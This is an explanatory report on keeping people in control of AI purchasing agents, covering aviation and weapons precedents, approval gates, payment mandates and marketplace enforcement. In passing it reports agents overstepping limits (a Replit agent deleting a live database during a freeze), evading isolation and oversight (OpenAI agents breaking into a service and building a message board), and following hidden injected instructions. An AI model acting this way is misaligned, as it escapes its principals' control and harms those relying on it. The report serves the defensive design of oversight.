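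A badly designed circuit breaker can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. China introduced one in January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January it closed the market within half an hour of the opening, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The regulator suspended it after four days. The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time without a similar collapse.

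These rules apply to orders from any kind of program, so they already cover AI agents that trade shares. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, discussed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop and how to restrict what agents do, but it created no new duties. In 2011, the advisory committee had come close to the proposed division of oversight when it questioned whether a program should ever execute a large order far below the market price "without a pause for human review".

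### How two aircraft agree on a manoeuvre

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance unit called TCAS II. Two of these units can form something like a temporary coalition. They usually belong to different airlines, they exchange messages for less than a minute, and they carry out one task together. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) explains how this works:

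1. About once a second, each unit sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. The replies give their altitude, and the time a reply takes gives the distance.
2. The unit divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest. It warns the pilots of traffic 20 to 48 seconds ahead, depending on altitude, and recommends a manoeuvre 15 to 35 seconds ahead.
3. The unit works out whether climbing or descending would give more separation. If it chooses to climb, it tells the other unit not to pass above it, which leaves the other aircraft to go below.
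4. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice.
5. The pilots have about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. When the danger has passed, the exchange ends.

Suppose the units recommend a manoeuvre 30 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, the pilots respond five seconds later, and each aircraft then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Each changes altitude by up to 625 feet in the remaining 25 seconds. They gain up to 1,250 feet of separation if one climbs and the other descends, but none if both descend.

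This is much simpler than buying pumps, because there is no price to settle and neither airline, wanting to avoid a collision, has anything to gain by misleading the other. The designers decided in advance how to break a tie over which aircraft climbs, and every unit follows that rule, so the units don't bargain. The pilots fly the manoeuvre and can refuse it. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can also fly it, an option Airbus introduced on the A380 in 2009.

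### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet operated by Russia's Bashkirian Airlines and a Boeing cargo jet operated by DHL approached each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried working TCAS units. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reconstructed the last minute before they collided in its report of May 2004.

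| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both units warn their crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The units tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

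The units had coordinated opposite manoeuvres. The Boeing's crew followed its unit, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the unit's instruction was to climb, but the crew kept following the controller. They had some reason to, because their aircraft's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The investigators found that international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

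The controller in Zurich did not know what the units had recommended. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried repeatedly to call him, but could not get through.

Either his instruction or the units alone would probably have separated the aircraft. With only his instruction, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. A person who redirects one member of a coalition formed by machines, without knowing what the members have agreed, can cause a disaster even if the person's plan and the machines' plan would each have worked alone. The hospitals could have the same problem on a small scale. If a manager at one of them cut her agent's order from 250 pumps to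 200 after the others had committed to a price for 1,000, all four would lose the larger discount.

An almost identical conflict had occurred 17 months earlier over Japan. One Japan Airlines jet descended on a controller's instruction although its unit recommended a climb, while another descended as its own unit recommended. The pilots saw each other's aircraft and avoided a collision with abrupt manoeuvres that injured about 100 people. Human decisions in the last seconds both created the danger and averted it. The pilots were reacting to an aircraft they could see, whereas the controller was working from radar and did not know what the units were recommending.

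In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, revised its procedures to require pilots to follow the manoeuvre given by TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilots report the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change their flight path. A later version of the TCAS software is better at detecting when one crew is not complying and reversing the instruction to the other.

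### The Patriot errors of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies whatever its radar detects. In one mode the crew decides whether to fire, and in another the system fires automatically unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted his aircraft, but nobody died.

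A British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March was the first to be shot down. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary of May 2004, the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system that should have identified it as friendly did not work. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Ministry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

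A person therefore approved the first shooting before it happened. The crew had little independent evidence to challenge the classification, because their unit's communications equipment had not arrived and they had no wider picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew was ordered to make its launchers ready. Nobody had ordered the crew to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

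The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, reviewed Patriot's record in a January 2005 report. It noted that Patriot had successfully, or probably successfully, engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If only one friendly sortie in 10,000 had looked like a missile, there would have been about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Software monitors have the same problem with rare events. The Board also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews learned to trust it. It recommended involving operators more, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible.

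Aviation authorities moved in the opposite direction after Überlingen, and both approaches may be right. TCAS receives altitude reports from cooperating aircraft, and following its instructions does little harm even when the alarm is false. A Patriot has to identify objects that may be disguised, and a false alarm can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. Its automatic mode exists because delay is also dangerous when the missile is real.

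### What the Pentagon requires

The US defence department sets out its rules on such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is one whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

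The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and much of that judgement takes place before anyone activates the weapon:

- Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.
- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt to it.
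- The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Operators must have training, a readable display, and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off.

Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attack are exempt from the senior review if they target objects such as missiles and not people, but they must still meet the other requirements. The exemption covers situations in which people have the least time to intervene, so safety depends mostly on the tests and the limits on area and duration. A supervisor whose only information is the weapon's own classification, as in the Tornado case, can meet the definition of supervision without being able to supervise in practice.

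### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

| Case | Who had set the limits | Time for a person to act | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Mini futures, 2010 | the fund and the exchange | five-second pause | left the pause to software |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Knight, without connecting them to its orders | about 45 minutes | spread the fault, then stopped it |
| Japan, 2001 | designers and aviation authorities | seconds | gave and followed a conflicting instruction, then avoided the collision by sight |
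| Überlingen, 2002 | designers and aviation authorities | 36 seconds after the units' instruction | gave and followed a conflicting instruction |
| Tornado, 2003 | designers and the US Army | about a minute | accepted the wrong classification |

More time did not reliably produce better decisions. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and for a while made matters worse. The Japanese pilots saved both aircraft with only seconds to act, because they could see the danger directly and knew what to do about it. This fits the research on vigilance and automation bias, which gives little reason to expect good results from a person who only watches a screen.

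A pause also helps only if stopping is safe. An exchange can stop trading, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers had to choose a rule that both machines would follow without a pause. Most purchases by AI agents are more like trading because they can usually wait, but stopping an agent that controls a hospital's vaccine refrigerator could spoil the vaccines.

The comparison is weaker for testing. TCAS chooses among a small set of manoeuvres, so its designers could simulate enormous numbers of encounters before anyone relied on it. Nobody could test an open-ended AI agent as thoroughly. Narrow software can fail too, as Knight's did, but investigators could trace that failure to a setting, a missing update and a misplaced counter. They can seldom explain a language model's choice as exactly, and the next version of the model may behave differently.

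These older systems also have a known operator. Every order on a US exchange goes through a registered broker, every TCAS unit has an identification number, and every Patriot has a commander. By contrast, OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

Circuit breakers depend on a number that shows when something is wrong. Exchanges use prices, and a circuit breaker for purchasing agents could use a coalition's total spending, but no comparable number shows that an agent has revealed the most its principal would pay. Agents may also look for a way around a pause, which trading programs do not do. Some of OpenAI's agents that were cut off from each other built themselves a message board.

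AI agents are easier to oversee than air defences in one respect, because people can decide how long the agents take. Air defences have to respond before a missile hits, but the four hospitals' agents finished in 40 seconds only because nobody had instructed them to take longer.

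## How can the requirement be built into what agents are able to do?

A hospital can make its agent wait for a person by withholding something the agent needs to act, such as the digital signature that a supplier requires on every order. Just telling the agent to wait is much weaker, because language models sometimes ignore instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol likewise withholds the means of payment from an agent until other software has checked a signed permission. Delays can also help. If the pump order took effect 30 minutes after the agents agreed on it, the agents could still bargain in 40 seconds, and four people would have time to object.

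### Why an instruction is not enough

In July 2025, in an incident that Reid and colleagues mention, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a live database. Its user, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a program would no longer have access to the live data.

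An instruction in a prompt is one part of the text a model reads. A supplier's message is another, and it may contain commands too, as some messages did in the MIT-led negotiation competition. Even without an attacker, small failure rates add up. If a spending rule applies to an agent's decisions 10,000 times a year and the agent obeys it 99.9% of the time, it breaks the rule about ten times a year.

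*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares how agent frameworks enforce rules. In TrustAgent, the agent consults written safety rules, so whether it obeys them depends on the same model they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI's AgentKit lets a developer add approval steps to an agent's workflow. These steps do stop the agent, but only where the developer has added them. The paper proposes ArbiterOS, a separate program with fixed rules that every action must go through.

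The separate program could have gaps in its rules as well, but the effect of a gap matters more. A missing rule lets a bad order through if the agent already holds the hospital's ordering password. If the agent doesn't hold the password, a missing rule blocks a good order instead, and someone will soon complain.

### One order through an approval gate

An approval gate is a program outside the agent that controls something the agent needs. Suppose the pump supplier accepts only signed orders, and the gate at each hospital holds the hospital's signing key. At one hospital, the joint order would go through seven steps.

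| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent sends the gate the contract and a short form: supplier, 1,000 pumps, $800,000 in total, $200,000 for this hospital |
| Policy check | Fixed rules compare the $800,000 with the hospital's $300,000 limit |
| Hold | The gate stores the contract and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word |
| Human decision | A purchasing manager logs in, reads the contract and approves it |
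| One-time credential | The gate creates a signature that works once, for this contract only, within ten minutes |
| Execution | The gate sends the signed order to the supplier |
| Record | The gate stores the request, the rule it applied, the manager's name, the time and the supplier's reply |

If the supplier's agent changes the price during the hold, the hash no longer matches, and the manager has to approve the new contract. The agent never holds the signature, so it cannot reuse it for another order.

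The gate takes work to build, and each order it holds is delayed and takes up staff time. Older ordering systems with one shared password may not support it. The hospital also can't order anything from this supplier while the gate is down.

The gate doesn't work if a manager approves requests without reading them, and an agent can avoid it if it has another route to the supplier. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. To prevent this, an organisation can let its agents connect only to services on a fixed list. Luo and Leon-Garcia mention one tool that can do this, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in a closed environment with rules on the files, credentials and networks they can reach. Such tools are also software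 and can have flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke into an internal service while supposedly isolated.

The gate also cannot stop the agent from making a commitment that requires no signature, such as accepting a supplier's offer by message. The hospital can reduce this risk by telling suppliers beforehand, ideally in a written agreement with each, that only orders with the gate's signature bind the hospital.

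Withholding also works for secrets. Reid and colleagues suggest giving agents placeholders instead of real data, so that an agent would handle "patient 17" and a separate program would insert the name only where the recipient is allowed to have it. This makes the agent less useful, because it can't check a dose against a patient's weight if the weight is hidden. A bargaining limit is harder to hide. An agent that isn't told its hospital would pay $1,000 a pump can't state that figure, but it has to find out whether an offer is acceptable. If it forwards every question the supplier's agent asks to the gate and reports the answer, five questions can be enough to locate the limit. The gate would therefore have to restrict how many answers it gives.

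### Authority that narrows and expires

A purchasing agent may start other agents to help it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each helper less authority than the agent that started it, as in this invented example.

| Agent | What it may do | Up to | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | buy pumps from three approved suppliers | $250,000 | Friday at 5 p.m. |
| Quote agent | read the three suppliers' price lists | $0 | one hour after it starts |
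| Ordering agent | request one order from the chosen supplier | $200,000 | 15 minutes after it starts |

If a supplier hides an instruction in its price list, the quote agent may follow it. The quote agent can't spend money, but it could ask the ordering agent to buy something. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, and language models are prone to it because they tend to treat requests from other agents as legitimate. The gate therefore has to check which agent originally made a request and what that agent was allowed to request.

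The gate also has to keep one running total for all the ordering agents. Otherwise, ten of them with $200,000 each could together spend $2 million, eight times the purchasing agent's own limit.

Permissions also change while agents work. In Reid and colleagues' example, the agent buying servers read its spending limit only at the start, when it was $20,000. The limit was then lowered to $10,000, but the agent didn't check it again and closed a deal above the new limit. After that, the company's practical recourse was the marketplace's dispute process.

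Suppose the price was $15,000. A gate that checked the current limit when the agent tried to commit would have blocked the purchase, because the limit was by then $10,000. If the agent's permission had instead expired every hour, the new limit would have reached the agent within an hour, but a three-day negotiation would have required 72 automatic renewals. Both methods halt purchasing whenever the access system is down, and neither helps a company that discovers its mistake after the deal.

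Shutting down an agent doesn't necessarily shut down the agents it started. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which the stop signal passes to every sub-agent, with a time limit on each sub-agent in case the signal fails. Suppose a hospital stops its purchasing agent but the signal never reaches 12 sub-agents, each making one call a second. They could make up to 10,800 more calls with a 15-minute limit, or 720 with a one-minute limit, though the shorter limit would require constant renewals for longer tasks.

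Cancelling the sub-agents' permissions at the gate is a useful backup, because an agent that keeps running can no longer commit the hospital to anything. Shutdown doesn't reverse orders the supplier has already accepted or stop the other three hospitals' agents.

### What the user signs in a payment mandate

Card payments normally rely on the customer pressing "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, replaces this with a mandate, a signed and limited grant of authority. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet.

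The user signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. The merchant and the credential provider may use their own AI agents, but ordinary software with fixed rules must check the mandates.

AP2's *Flow Examples* goes through a purchase with the user present:

1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The trusted surface shows the user the cart and the payment. The user confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and signs both mandates.
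3. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and only then issues a payment token.
4. The merchant checks that the hash in the checkout mandate matches the cart it signed, and starts the payment.
5. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and the agent receives signed receipts.

A user who will be absent signs "open" mandates that set conditions and identify the agent's key. Once the agent finds a suitable cart, it uses that key to sign "closed" mandates for the cart.

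| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | the exact cart and payment | conditions, such as the items, merchants, top price and expiry time |
| What the agent signs | nothing | the final cart and payment |
| What the merchant checks | the signature, and that the cart is the one it created | the same, plus every condition on the cart |
| When the user sees the final cart | before paying | possibly only afterwards |

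In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user gives an agent permission, valid for one hour, to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop for up to $200. The agent buys them for $199. A user can also set a total budget, a schedule for repeat purchases and a range of payment dates. A merchant who is unsure whether a cart meets the conditions can send it back for the user to approve.

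The maximum price is part of the payment mandate, so the merchant does not need to see it while setting the price. Unless the shopping agent reveals the maximum in conversation, this protects the kind of secret that the hospital's agent might give away.

The mandates have several weaknesses:

- Software can enforce only conditions it can check. The documentation gives the example of buying two concert tickets close to the stage for no more than $1,000. The standard conditions can express the $1,000, but "close to the stage" would need a list of acceptable tickets or a new kind of condition.
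- The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, yet it leaves it to the agent not to use one open mandate for several purchases. A budget works only if whoever checks it keeps a running total.
- The company that provides the agent may sign on the user's behalf, and one company may fill all the roles. The signature then proves only that the company claims to have the user's consent.
- The units are easy to confuse. The documentation defines the price range in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, and its example of a budget is 1,000.00. A program that confused dollars with cents would set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

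AP2 also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another. Each of the four hospitals could sign a mandate for its own 250 pumps, but AP2 has no standard way for them to authorise one agent to order all 1,000. The signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but they do not determine who bears the loss.

### How far AP2 has spread, and Mastercard's alternative

The AP2 roadmap limited version 0.1 to payments with the user present. Version 0.2 added payments made in the user's absence when Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for log-in standards, in April 2026. The documentation still described version 0.2 in late August. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains that the company wants the protocol to be independent of any one platform. A FIDO working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is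 using AP2 as a starting point for standards.

American Express and PayPal were among the companies that backed AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. This is weak evidence of use, because a company can back a protocol without processing any payments through it. In its guide *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, the payment processor Worldline encourages merchants to prepare for the protocol, which suggests that many had yet to adopt it.

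Under Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, Mastercard registers an agent and issues it a token, which is a substitute card number for that agent only. The cardholder can limit or cancel the token. Payments use the existing card network, so shops have less to change than with AP2. But the bank that approves a card payment normally sees the merchant and the amount, not the items, so a token with a $250,000 limit would not stop an agent from buying 250 pumps of the wrong model.

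Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a signed record of what the cardholder authorised. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* reports that Google and Mastercard introduced it together. The FIDO working group is drawing on both Verifiable Intent and AP2, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, so the two may end up in one standard.

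### Strong customer authentication in the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that a payer initiates. The customer must provide at least two of three things: something only they know (a PIN), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a customer who pays online must also be able to see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee.

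AP2's procedure for a user who is present fits these rules well, because the user sees the exact cart and then authenticates. An absent user is a problem. When that user signs the open mandate, the price may still be a range and the shop one of several, so there is no exact amount or payee to tie the code to. Neither EU text mentions AI agents, and the payment company has to find another legal basis:

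- An exemption may apply. The regulation exempts, within limits, online payments of up to €30, payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments of up to €500 that a provider with very low fraud rates considers low-risk.
- The merchant may initiate the payment, as with a subscription. The customer then authenticates when setting up the arrangement and not for each later charge. It is doubtful whether this covers a purchase that the customer's own agent starts.
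- The company can call the customer back to authenticate. AP2 allows this through 3-D Secure, the check that many banks already use for online card payments.

Calling the customer back is the safest choice legally, but it removes much of the benefit of letting an agent buy concert tickets while its user is asleep.

The rules would give a European hospital less protection than they give a consumer. The regulation exempts payments that businesses make through dedicated corporate systems from authentication, if the national authority is satisfied that these systems are secure enough. Authentication also protects only the payment. If a hospital's agent orders pumps and the invoice arrives 30 days later, the hospital may already owe the money, whether or not anyone confirms the payment.

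### Slowing the commitment and not the conversation

A clearance period is a fixed delay before an agreement takes effect, during which a principal can cancel it. With a 30-minute clearance period, the four hospitals' agents would still find each other and settle the joint order in 40 seconds. Each hospital's purchasing manager would then receive the contract and have 30 minutes to cancel it. At four words a second, a manager could read 7,200 words in that time, which is enough for most supply contracts but not for the 9,600-word description of what the agents did.

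An order held at a checkpoint does not go through if nobody responds, whereas an order in a clearance period does, so the value of a clearance period depends on how many people look in time. In the table, as before, each manager who reads the contract independently catches 60% of errors.

| Chance that each manager looks in time | Chance that at least one of the four stops a bad order |
|---|---|
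| 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 0% | 0% |

In practice the managers may not be independent, because each may assume another has read the contract. A clearance period also can't undo any disclosures the agents made while bargaining.

Part of the burden falls on the supplier, which has to hold 1,000 pumps and a price for half an hour without knowing whether it has a sale. The hospitals also need a rule for what happens when one of them cancels. If the other three stayed bound, they would pay $225,000 each instead of $200,000. If a single cancellation released everyone, one hospital could threaten to cancel unless it got a larger share of the discount. A deposit forfeited on cancellation would discourage such threats, but it would also discourage a manager who had found a real mistake from cancelling. The contract could return the deposit to a hospital that points to a specific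 error.

Reid and colleagues also propose compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market. They worry that thousands of shopping agents could react to the same price cut at once, push the price back up, and then switch to another seller. A delay gives sellers and regulators time to respond, but buyers have to act on older prices.

Rate limits and caps on the number of agents restrict how much can go wrong before somebody steps in. Multiplying the limits gives the worst case:

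Largest possible commitment = agents × orders per agent per hour × largest order × hours until someone stops them

If 20 agents can each place six orders an hour, at up to $500 an order, they can spend at most $30,000 in the half hour it takes someone to respond. Without a cap on the number of agents, this total would have no upper bound, because an agent could get around its rate limit by starting more agents. The limits apply equally to good and bad orders. They would not stop a single disastrous contract within the $500 maximum, and during an emergency they could block a ward that urgently needs 200 different items. Staff therefore need a way to raise the limits quickly.

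The last control on pace is to have both agents restate the terms before committing so that software can compare the two statements, which takes almost no time. The comparison would catch an order in which one side recorded 1,000 pumps and the other 100, but not one in which both wrote "delivery by 1 June" and only the supplier meant the day the pumps leave its warehouse. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations agree on definitions of such terms beforehand.

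### What is already in use

Most of these controls exist in some form, but often for people or for simpler software.

| Control | In use | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | approval steps in Claude Code and AgentKit | ArbiterOS; Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, which has a prototype |
| Narrow, expiring permissions | common in company access systems | narrower authority each time one agent hands work to another |
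| Payment mandates | AP2 version 0.2, with sample programs; no sign yet of wide use | a FIDO standard |
| Strong customer authentication | binding in the EU since September 2019 | a settled rule for purchases by agents while the user is absent |
| Clearance period | a 14-day right to withdraw from most online purchases, for EU consumers | clearance periods for deals between companies' agents |
| Rate limits and caps | common in online services | limits that cover an agent and everything it starts |
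| Structured acknowledgement | the merchant's signed cart in AP2, from one side only | matching statements from both agents |

The payment controls are the most developed, but they mainly suit a consumer who pays a shop, so the four hospitals would have to build more of the system themselves. Any of them could install a gate tomorrow that delays its signature by 30 minutes, but the supplier could sell the pumps to someone else in the meantime. A clearance period that holds the price for all four requires the supplier's agreement.

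## Who can enforce it when the agents belong to different organisations?

A hospital can make its own agent wait for a person, but it can't control the other three hospitals' agents. A marketplace where the four agents meet could require all of them to wait, and could pause them if something went wrong. If they meet on the open internet, nobody can do either. Regulators can inspect premises and order an AI system off the market, but the law gives them little power over a group of agents that existed for 40 seconds.

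### One owner, a shared rulebook or neither

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance any two agents are guaranteed to share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept the same rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or adopt from a marketplace. In the third, agents interact on public infrastructure and no rules bind them all.

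The pump order could happen in any of these settings. One company might own all four hospitals, the agents might meet in a purchasing marketplace, or they might find each other on the web.

| | One owner | Shared rulebook | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand a human decision? | the owner, for every agent | each hospital for its own agent; the marketplace for all four, if its rules allow | each hospital, for its own agent only |
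| Who can see that a person decided? | the owner, in its own logs | each hospital for itself; the others only if members share records | each hospital for itself; the others only if it offers proof |
| Who can stop the group? | the owner | the marketplace; a hospital can only withdraw its own agent | nobody; a hospital can only withdraw its own agent |

A single owner can intervene, but won't necessarily do so quickly. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a project in which agents from several developers share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four of them were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each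 agent had searched for more than eight hours before a person ended the search.

An owner also has to know which agent did what. If five agents order supplies through one shared account, the log shows that the account bought 250 pumps but not which agent ordered them or for whom. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent its own identity and naming a person responsible for it. Companies can do this with existing technology.

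Under a shared rulebook, a marketplace could require a person to approve every joint order above $300,000. It can't see how a hospital approves its orders, so it would have to ask for proof, such as the purchasing manager's digital signature. The signature would show that somebody used the manager's key, but not that she had read the contract.

On the open internet, a hospital can still refuse to deal with any agent that offers no such proof. But it may not know who controls the agents it deals with, and ten agents that recommend a supplier could all belong to that supplier. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents per person.

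Stopping a harmful group of agents is even harder if it operates across several platforms, because each operator can halt only its own part. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to plan a joint halt, and that an operator who triggered one might have no legal protection against claims for the interruption.

### What remains after a coalition disbands

Four agents can exchange messages in six different pairs. Each hospital's log covers only the three pairs that include its own agent, or half. In a coalition of ten, there are 45 pairs and each log covers nine, or a fifth.

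An investigator therefore has to combine logs from several organisations. Because every message has a sender and a recipient, the logs of any three of the four hospitals contain all the messages. If two hospitals have deleted their logs, the messages between those two are lost, and the agents may have settled on a supplier in those messages.

Even a full set of messages may not explain the choice. If the second hospital's agent proposed the supplier after a web search, only that hospital has a record of the search. The order of events can also be unclear. In a 40-second negotiation, two clocks that differ by three seconds can make an answer appear to come before the question.

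Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may not find the cause of a failure. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to spot in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many reasonable actions together. Better records help with the first two problems, but investigators would still find no single culprit if each of the four agents had rounded its order up by 25 pumps to reach the discount.

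The problem gets worse over time. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply to an ordinary purchasing agent, and even if it did, a fault in a pump could take longer than that to appear. By then the agents may no longer be running, leaving only the principals to answer for the order.

### Identities, joined logs and a register

The first remedy is a credential that ties each agent to the person or organisation it acts for. For a hospital's agent, an issuer would check that the hospital exists and sign a credential with the hospital's name, the agent's number and an expiry date. Other agents would check the issuer's signature before dealing with that agent.

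Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for this are mature but that agents have no widely trusted issuer. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates that let a browser check it has reached the right site. Those certificates became almost universal. Nobody has yet found the money or the authority to do the same for agents.

Cancelling a credential is difficult too, because an issuer can't reliably notify everyone who might check it. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly. Short expiry times suit a coalition that lasts 40 seconds better than an agent that runs for months.

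A credential also helps make penalties last. Idowu and colleagues point out that if a marketplace bans an agent, its developer can change 1% of the model's parameters and relaunch it as a new one. The marketplace would do better to ban the principal. A dishonest principal could set up a new company, but this takes more time and money than copying a program.

The second remedy is to make the separate logs easy to check against each other. Each hospital would record its own agent's actions and sign that segment of the log. The sender and the recipient of a message would both store its hash, so an investigator could compare the two hashes to see whether either side had changed the text. But a signature shows only that the hospital vouches for its record, and two hospitals could agree to sign the same false account. Competitors could also learn each other's prices from shared logs. It would be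 safer for an independent party to hold the logs, or for each hospital to hand over its segment only when something has gone wrong.

The third remedy is to settle responsibility before anything happens. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching it to roles agreed in advance, so that it does not depend on finding the one agent that made the decisive mistake. A marketplace could apply this to coalitions by requiring them to register before they commit. The entry for the pump order might be:

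- members: the four hospitals;
- purpose: 1,000 pumps from one supplier;
- total value: $800,000;
- responsible party: the second hospital;
- closing date: 30 days after delivery.

Software could file this in a fraction of a second. The register would also give each hospital's approval gate the $800,000 total from a source other than its own agent, provided the marketplace checked the figure against the order. Agents could still coordinate without registering and place four orders that look unconnected. They could also name a responsible party with no money, unless the marketplace required a deposit or insurance.

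### What a marketplace can enforce

A marketplace operator can see patterns that no single participant can. Reid and colleagues suggest that the operator look for prices that move together and bids that reinforce each other, and pause trading automatically when these cross a limit. For shared resources, they advise keeping the limit secret because agents that knew it could stay just below it, and the same reasoning applies to marketplaces.

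Idowu and colleagues describe three levels of exclusion. The marketplace first restricts a suspect agent to low-value deals and watches it more closely, then removes it for a fixed period, and finally bans it for good. Institutions already exclude companies for misconduct. The World Bank excluded Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years over collusive and fraudulent practices in an airport project.

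Idowu and colleagues also report a simulation by Chica and colleagues of pricing programs that learn by trial and error. Without intervention, the programs learned to collude. When the researchers penalised any price above the market average, collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. A real marketplace would struggle to copy this, because it can't change how a seller trains its agent. It could charge a fee on above-average prices instead, but that would also penalise a seller with a better product. The fee would also miss sellers who all raised their prices equally, because none of them would be above the average.

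Supervision could also help with failures that involve no wrongdoing. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, consider a market in which agents license books, music and other works. Suppose a creator's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, while the buyer's agent leaves after two. They never reach a deal, although both principals want one. Neither principal would easily discover why, but a marketplace operator who saw thousands of such failures could. Jurcys and Fenwick propose combining legal rules, technical protocols and supervision of the market as a whole.

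A marketplace that earns a commission has a reason to set loose limits. At a 1% commission, pausing $10 million of trade would cost it $100,000 if that trade did not return. Participants would therefore need an outside check on when it pauses trading.

By December 2026 parts of each remedy were in use, mostly for people, companies or single organisations.

| Remedy | In use | Not yet established |
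|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to a principal | inside companies and in some payment schemes | a trusted issuer for agents in general |
| Joined logs | logging inside one company | a common system that joins logs across companies |
| Registered coalition | joint ventures and bidding groups formed by people | a register for coalitions of agents |
| Marketplace enforcement | bans on sellers, trading halts on stock exchanges | a halt that works across marketplaces |

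### Which regulator would investigate?

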